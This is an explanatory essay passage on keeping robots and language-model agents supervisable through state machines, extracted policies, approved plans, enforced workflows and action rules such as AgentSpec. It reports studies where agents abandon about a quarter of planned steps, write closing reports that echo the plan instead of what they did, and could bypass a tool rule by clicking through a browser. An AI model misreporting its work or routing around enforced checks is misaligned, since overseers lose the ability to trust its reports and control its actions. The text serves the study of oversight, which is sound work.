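Language models can write state machines too. In *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning*, Ratnayake, Pritchard and colleagues (2026) compared their state-machine format with the behaviour trees of the original BTGenBot on five navigation tasks. With three OpenAI models, 90 per cent of the state machines were correct, against 54 per cent of the trees. The researchers attribute the difference partly to states having a simpler meaning. But when the prompt contained an example, all 150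 trees and 145 of 149 state machines were correct. Without an example, only 13 of 150 trees were correct, against 126 state machines. The two systems also used different prompts, so the result may reflect how well each prompt explained its format more than any advantage of state machines.

Stronger checks predict what a plan will do. *GAVEL* (2026) works through a plan one action at a time in a model of the world and makes obvious repairs itself, such as opening a container before the robot reaches into it. It returns other problems to the language model. SHRIMP, a system by Schroder and colleagues, checks whether the gripper will be close enough to grasp each object and whether the arms will hit each other or anything else, then corrects the position or path.

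These checks mostly catch steps that can't work. *SIMMER* (2026), a test of generated cooking plans, also looks for latent failures, in which the robot can carry out every step but the food ends up contaminated or undercooked. Its developers listed those bad outcomes in advance, but nobody had done that for the warehouse's fire exit.

Omissions may be the hardest errors for a human reader to spot, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. *VerifyLLM* (2025) found that plans from five small language models left out 10 to 11 necessary actions on average, including safety checks. Today's larger models probably omit far fewer, but a reader still needs a list of required steps to check the plan against.

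### Extracting a readable policy from a network

Engineers can also train a network first and then look for simple rules that behave like it. The best-known early method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018. It produces a decision tree, a branching series of questions such as "is the ball to the left of the paddle?" that ends in an action. The method works in rounds:

1. Let the current policy control the system, starting with the network itself, and record the states it reaches.
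2. Record what the network would do in each of those states.
3. Give more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly, according to the network's own estimates.
4. Fit a new decision tree to all the data so far, and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

The first step matters because a tree that makes small mistakes drifts into states the network would never have reached, and it must learn how to act in them. VIPER's trees could balance a pole on a cart and play versions of the video game Pong, and they were simple enough that the researchers could prove properties of them. In the same year, Verma and colleagues extracted short programs instead of trees. Both methods worked with a few named quantities, such as a ball's position, whereas a decision tree that tested the brightness of individual pixels would be explicit but unreadable.

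*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) extracts a state machine from the learned policy of a robot that acts on images, without anyone labelling the stages of the task. It evaluates the method by success rate on tasks that include inserting a peg, stacking blocks in different orders and sorting objects by colour. Success rate is a sensible measure for a controller, but it doesn't show whether a supervisor could say what each extracted state means.

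The usual measure of how well an extracted policy imitates its network is fidelity, the share of test states in which both choose the same action:

fidelity = (number of states with the same action) / (number of states tested)

This average depends on which states the test includes. Suppose engineers extract rules from a network that drives the warehouse robot, then compare the rules with the network on 100,000 decisions from ordinary nights. In 20 of those decisions, a person steps out from behind a rack. The network brakes, but the rules do not, because the extraction merged this rare case with normal driving.

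| Situation | Decisions | Same action | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 99,980 | 99,900 | 99.92% |
| Person steps out | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 100,000 | 99,900 | 99.9% |

Despite a fidelity of 99.9 per cent, the robot would never brake for a person who stepped out. At one decision a second, it would face about six decisions involving people stepping out in an eight-hour shift. A smaller test of 1,000 randomly sampled decisions would have an 82 per cent chance of including none of the 20, and so of missing the problem.

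VIPER's weighting reduces this risk, provided that the network correctly estimates how harmful a mistake would be in each state and that the dangerous states appear in the data. Engineers should also stage dangerous situations and report fidelity for them separately. Even if the rules and the network agree in all 300 staged cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

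Once the extracted rules control the robot, engineers need to know whether the rules themselves are safe, which they can check with a model checker. Rules that match the network closely can still be unsafe, because they may copy dangerous behaviour from it. If the network stays in control and the rules only explain it, every disagreement between them is a potential false explanation, as with the surrogate models for the survey boats.

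### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and directly produces a robot's movements. It does not need a tree, a state machine or a list of skills. The case for replacing explicit models with VLAs is that designers cannot name every situation in advance, and that dividing a task into named steps loses details the next movement may need, such as how an object sits in the gripper.

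Recent results support part of this case by showing that a VLA no longer needs an external plan for every task with several steps. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to improve a VLA whose inputs were only text and images. This raised its success rate on LIBERO-Long, a benchmark of simulated multi-step tasks, from 17.3 to 97.6 per cent. *ManualVLA* (2025) describes a single model that writes its own list of subgoals and carries them out. On three long tasks with a real robot, the model improved the completion rate by 15 to 30 per cent over the best system that split the work into levels.

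According to *Behavior-Skill* (2026), recent VLAs typically score above 80 per cent on short tasks, but the best reported result on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of longer household activities, was 31.4 per cent.

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest direct comparison in favour of explicit planning. A simulated robot arm had to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of blocks from one place to another without putting a larger block on a smaller one. One system combined an explicit planner with learned movement skills. The others used π0, an openly available VLA.

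| | Planner with learned skills | Best result with π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 50 stacking moves | 300 recordings, half of them complete games |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% |
| Four blocks, not seen in training | 78% | 0% |

The gap would probably be smaller for a task like clearing a table, because the puzzle has strict rules that suit a planner. π0 also already has a successor. Duggan and colleagues tested a version of π0 that received correct step-by-step plans, and it did no better than 34 per cent with three blocks either, so poor planning does not fully explain the gap. The explicit system also had better movement skills for this task and, as with the strawberries, a good outer layer does not make up for a weak skill.

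These experiments measure whether robots finish tasks, not whether people can supervise them. Even when a VLA succeeds 97.6 per cent of the time, the supervisor has no rules to read before deployment and can't trace a failure to a named step. Ratnayake and colleagues argue for keeping explicit models for these reasons, and because such models have predictable fallbacks. Their argument is sound for the choice of action, but it doesn't extend to the movements within a learned skill.

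Supervisors may be able to combine a readable model with a learned one. In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026) combine a VLA that handles surgical instruments with a graph of steps, dependencies and branches, and a memory of which steps are complete. In the warehouse, a VLA could work out how to lift an awkward pallet while a behaviour tree controlled when it may start, which areas it must keep clear and when it must stop. But if the tree's only action were "tidy the loading dock", the network would determine nearly all of the robot's behaviour.

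A VLA can also plan internally, but people may not be able to read the plan. *Coarse-to-Control* (2026) has the model first predict a rough outline of its movements in the same code it uses for motor commands. This improved performance, especially on long tasks, but the outline is not written as steps in words. *ManualVLA*'s subgoals are easier to read, although they may contain minor inaccuracies. However, a readable plan may not control the robot's movements, even when the same network produces both. Engineers can test this by editing the plan. If they change "left shelf" to "right shelf" and the robot still goes left, the supervisor should not rely on the plan to predict what the robot will do.

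## Plans and workflows for AI agents built on language models

A software agent built on a language model works in a loop. The model receives a goal, selects a tool such as a file editor, a web browser or a payment service, reads the result and selects the next tool, until its output marks the job as finished. This loop contains no behaviour model that a supervisor could read. Developers add structure in four main ways, some of which limit what the agent can do, while others only describe its planned actions.

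| Structure | What a supervisor can read | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Plan shown for approval | Steps in ordinary language | When work starts, but not what follows, unless software checks each action against the plan |
| Fixed workflow | The steps and the conditions for moving between them | The order of steps and the tools available in each, but not the model's judgement within a step |
| Files passed between stages | Each stage's instructions and results | What the next stage receives, if a person has to start it |
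| Enforced rules on actions | When software blocks an action or asks a person | Every action that passes through the checkpoint |

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, has a careful form of plan approval. The user can edit any step, and the agent starts only when the user accepts the plan (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). If the plan needs to change later, the agent has to get approval again. But a language model decides whether the plan needs to change, so if it misses a departure from the plan, the user gets no approval request.

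*Interpretable Context Methodology* (Van Clief and McDermott, 2026) describes a folder-structure method that gives each stage of a job a numbered folder. A text file in the folder lists what the agent should read, do and write, and the user can correct the results before the next stage uses them. The agent could still misread or ignore the instructions. Of 33 users, 30 reported editing heavily at the first and last stages and only lightly in between. These reports came from informal conversations in an invitation-only community, and nobody has compared the method with a single long prompt on the same tasks. The method makes intermediate work easy to inspect, but there is no evidence yet on how many errors people catch.

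### One refund under a plan and under a workflow

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The order contains the kettle, at £40, and a toaster, at £25. The shop refunds a faulty item once, and a supervisor must approve anything above £50 in total. The agent proposes a free-form plan, and the supervisor approves it:

```
1. Find the customer's order.
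2. Check the returns policy.
3. Refund £40 for the kettle.
4. Email the customer.
```

The alternative is a workflow in the form of a state machine, which ordinary software enforces:

```
Find order --found--> Check policy
Check policy --eligible, up to £50--> Pay
Check policy --eligible, over £50--> Ask supervisor --approved--> Pay
Check policy --not eligible or unclear--> Hand to a person
Pay --confirmed--> Email customer
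Pay --no confirmation--> Look up payment
Look up payment --found--> Email customer
Look up payment --not found--> Hand to a person
```

Two ordinary faults then occur. The policy page fails to load at first, and the payment service sends the money but times out before confirming it.

| Event | Agent with the approved plan | Agent in the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Policy page fails to load | Assumes a broken kettle qualifies and moves on | Has no refund tool in this state, so it tries the page again |
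| Payment service times out | Sees an error and issues the refund again | Looks up the payment and finds it |
| Email to the customer | "We have refunded £40" | "We have refunded £40" |
| Money refunded | £80 | £40 |

Both of the first agent's payments match step 3 of its plan, so a supervisor who compared its actions with the steps could miss the mistake. The workflow prevents this mistake because the software holds the payment credentials and offers the refund tool only in the "Pay" state.

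The workflow still depends on the language model to read the customer's message. If the model identifies the wrong item, the workflow will refund £25 for a toaster that works. A behaviour tree whose conditions come from a neural network has the same problem.

### Rules that block actions

A developer can also let the agent plan freely but apply rules to its riskiest actions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language of the same name for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a set of conditions and a response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a fixed action or have the language model reconsider. The last response is the weakest because it leaves the decision with the model.

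Their introductory example asks for confirmation before the agent transfers money to anyone outside the user's family. A similar rule for the shop, with an invented condition, could be:

```
rule @inspect_refund
trigger Refund
check total_refunded_on_order_over(50)
enforce user_inspection
end
```

AgentSpec's conditions can use the agent's history, so this one adds the proposed refund to any earlier ones on the same order. The first £40 refund goes through. The second would bring the total to £80, so the software pauses and prompts the supervisor. A condition that checked only the size of each refund would have let both through.

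The rule applies only to the refund tool, so an agent with a web browser might still open the payment company's website and click "Refund" there. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate computers, points out that a click means little by itself but can confirm a destructive operation. Commands sent directly to a program are often easier to audit, but each can do more than a click. An enforced rule therefore prevents a result only to the extent that the developer controls every route to it.

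Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a simulated household robot or drive a simulated car. Without rules, the household agent carried out between 0 and 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

For the code-writing agent, the rules caught more than 90 per cent of unsafe programs. They flagged 333 programs, of which the researchers judged 58, or about one in six, to be harmless. Every request in the test was risky, so in ordinary work a much larger share of the interruptions would probably be needless.

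The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested, so the results don't show how well AgentSpec handles hazards nobody foresaw. They also had OpenAI's o1, now an old model, write rules from examples. For the household robot, about 96 per cent of what these rules blocked was dangerous, but they missed 29 per cent of the hazards. To catch those, a person reviewing the rules would have had to notice which ones were missing.

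### How often agents depart from their plans

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 attempts to fix bugs by a programming agent that was run with four different language models. The standard instructions gave the agent a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and validate the fix. No software enforced the plan, which the paper calls "only advisory".

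Their compliance score combines the share of planned phases that appear (a), the share that appear in the right order (b) and a measure that falls when the agent adds other phases (c):

compliance = (a × b × c)^(1/3)

An agent that finds and fixes the code but never reproduces the bug or validates the fix gets a = 0.5, b = 0.5 and c = 1, for a score of 0.63.

GPT-5 mini usually skipped the plan's step of reproducing the bug, while DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing to the plan but often left phases out or changed their order. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and increased the number of bugs fixed. On a harder set of bugs, compliance fell by an average of 13 per cent. Newer models may follow plans more closely, but a supervisor would need to measure their compliance to know.

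Data from everyday use show a similar pattern. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) drew on 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. It sorted planned and executed actions into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands. About a quarter of what the agents had said they would do never appeared in the log. These departures were not linked to whether a person later intervened. A language model extracted the plans, and in a hand-checked sample, 33 of the 171 steps it listed were not in the agent's text. Some of the "abandoned" steps may therefore never have been part of a plan.

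*CivBench* (2026) scored agents on whether they kept commitments they made while playing the strategy game Civilization VI, such as founding a second city. With half credit for partial completion, agents scored 40.8 per cent after five turns, 57.7 per cent after ten and 63.4 per cent after twenty. They therefore carried out some commitments late. They may also have had good reason to abandon others, because the score doesn't consider whether a commitment still made sense after the game had changed.

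None of these figures measures departures from a plan that a user had formally approved. Approval might make an agent more careful, especially if the software repeats the approved plan as the agent works. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) suggests that building software to carry out a particular plan structure is a more dependable remedy. Such software preserved the structure, while a general-purpose execution loop departed more from longer plans.

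### What people do with a plan

Plan approval also depends on people noticing when a plan is bad. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. It assigned each person to one of four groups, which differed in whether people could edit the agent's plan and whether they reviewed each step as the agent carried it out.

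Three of the six plans had flaws. Among people who could not edit the plans, 79 to 97 per cent trusted each flawed plan to produce the right result. One flawed plan looked complete but put two currency transactions into a single step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it made only one of the transactions.

The table shows the share of correct results overall and in three of the tasks:

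| | No involvement | Reviewed steps | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip (correct plan, poor execution) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Editing the plan helped with the currency task but made results worse for the alarm task, where the original plan had been correct. Reviewing steps helped with the trip, because the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request and people could correct it. The overall averages did not differ significantly. Involving people increased their workload and did not make their trust more accurate.

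The agent ran on GPT-3.5. Today's models write much better plans, but the automation conundrum suggests that people may review better plans less closely.

Professionals also rely heavily on plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits for agents in advance, worked out plans with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched the agents work. When reviewing, they assumed the plan accurately reflected what the agent had done. "I just look at the plan," one said. Some also took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

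These shortcuts are understandable, since most of the tasks were small and reading all of an agent's code takes a long time. But if agents skip about a quarter of what they plan, a developer who checks the plan instead of the work will often be wrong about what happened. Twelve of the developers worked for the same company, so developers elsewhere may work differently.

An agent's closing report doesn't reliably show where its work departed from its plan. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, reports mentioned about one action in eleven. That isn't necessarily a fault, since readers don't need to know every file the agent opened. More worryingly, the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. A developer who compares the report with the plan may therefore find that they match even though the agent did something different.

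Having another language model check the report may not help either. The researchers used one to judge whether the log supported the agents' claims. Of 63 claims that a human reader had rejected, it marked 37 as supported. The researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

### The case for plan previews and selective confirmation

Plan previews are still useful because they expose misunderstandings before the agent spends time on the wrong task. They also let people add information the agent lacks. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a laptop charger. The agent plans to search Amazon, but the user knows that the manufacturer sells the charger only on its own site and can correct the plan in a few seconds.

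Twelve people tried Magentic-UI for an hour each. They often edited plans to suit their preferences. Many thought the agent followed the plans faithfully, although three said it had not incorporated their changes. One participant called planning with the agent their favourite part of the interface from a safety perspective.

The researchers also tested the system on 162 research questions with a language model playing the user. With the simulated user's help, the share of correct answers rose from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent, although the agent asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks. The gain may not carry over to real users, because the simulated user had a human-written plan for each question and supplied the final answer in the 18 per cent of cases where the agent had none. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from reviewing the plan and how much from later help.

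Selective confirmation adds protection at the moment of an irreversible action, when a preview is weakest. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The software always asks the user about the "always" group, and a language model decides whether to ask about the "possibly" group. Participants wanted to approve payments and emails, but half thought they didn't need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket.

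This approach could interrupt people far less often. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied coding sessions that averaged 65 actions, excluding sessions with none. Only 0.3 per cent of actions matched their pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. If people had to confirm only those, they would get about one request every five sessions. But the pattern is too narrow for general use. It doesn't cover refunds or emails, and a series of steps that each look harmless can also do damage.

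### Why approving every step scales badly

Step-by-step approval becomes less practical as agents take on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. These were mainly software tasks with checkable answers.

Suppose an agent takes one action for every two minutes a skilled person would need. A 27-hour task then involves 810 actions. If a supervisor spends 30 seconds on each, approving them all takes six and three-quarter hours, while the agent waits. At five seconds each, approval takes just over an hour, but few people could judge a change to a large program that quickly. If the supervisor had to confirm only 0.3 per cent of the actions, the agent would make two or three requests.

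A success rate of one half also means that the supervisor has to check the result. Approving 810 steps may not reveal a failure, because each step can be reasonable while the overall approach is wrong. Tests, checks at the end of each stage and a review of the finished work are better uses of the same hours. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers already divide large jobs into small parts they can test separately. But the developers also felt they had to review the code again after every correction, so even reviewing at the end can take many rounds.

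### Approval fatigue and the overseer's skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that Bainbridge's point about lost skill also applies to AI agents. They add that the person who approves an agent's actions is usually the one who wants the job done. This gives that person a reason to keep clicking "yes" even before approval fatigue sets in.

Developers can train agents on people's reactions, which can create a problem that Bainbridge's operators did not face. If tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour such plans. The next version's plans are then easier to approve without thinking. This loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and do not report an actual case.

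Many of their remedies would suit the refund team:

- Before seeing the agent's proposal, the supervisor writes down what the refund should be. This makes it harder to drift into agreement.
- The software groups related actions into one batch, and checks automatically anything that needs no judgement, such as whether the amount matches the order.
- The shop occasionally plants a wrong refund among the requests. If the supervisor approves it, they probably need a break or more training.
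- Staff regularly process some refunds without the agent, and take turns at overseeing it.
- The person who approves refunds has no target for how many they process.

Several of these remedies have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors and timing people's decisions are forms of workplace surveillance. Managers could use the data to judge staff performance. Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder. The remedies draw on research into automation and decision-making, but the paper does not test them on people overseeing agents.

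Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long series of actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The first argument is stronger than the second, because rapid improvement in agents doesn't by itself show that people can't learn better habits.

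Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The reply is that better tools are necessary, but a tired person may not read an explanation, and no interface can change a bad shift pattern. The results of He and colleagues support this, because most people still trusted flawed plans that they could read in full.

The last objection is that well-aligned agents, meaning agents that reliably do what people want, will not need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on people's approval can't produce them if people approve carelessly. They also argue that agents flexible enough to serve users with conflicting needs will inevitably fail sometimes. These arguments make a good case for oversight today, but it is less clear that they would justify the same amount of human checking for a much more reliable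 agent.

### What fixed workflows give up

An enforced workflow avoids many of these requests by settling questions in advance, but it can handle only the cases its designers expected. Suppose the customer with the broken kettle would rather have a replacement, or the kettle leaked and ruined a tablecloth. A free-form agent could check the stock, offer a different model or work out reasonable compensation. The shop's workflow has no state for either situation, so it should hand the case to a person, but a badly designed workflow would refund £40 and close the case.

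Flexibility also matters when conditions change during a task. Magentic-UI's users liked that the agent revised its plan after an error, and one was frustrated when it stuck to a "set idea". Van Clief and McDermott say their folder method is awkward for jobs that branch automatically and unsuitable for agents that have to respond to one another quickly.

Giving an agent more steps to follow doesn't always improve its work. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a poor plan led to worse results than no plan at all. Even adding a sensible step, such as running the existing tests before starting, could reduce the number of bugs fixed when the step didn't match the model's usual way of working. These plans were only advice, so enforcing them could have a larger or smaller effect.

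For refunds, the shop doesn't need to specify every step in advance. The agent could read the customer's history, examine photographs and search for a replacement in any order, as long as it can move money only through the "Pay" state. The shop should also count how many cases end in "Hand to a person". If 30 in every 100 do, the workflow probably needs new branches, and staff rushing through the extra cases may start approving them without reading them.
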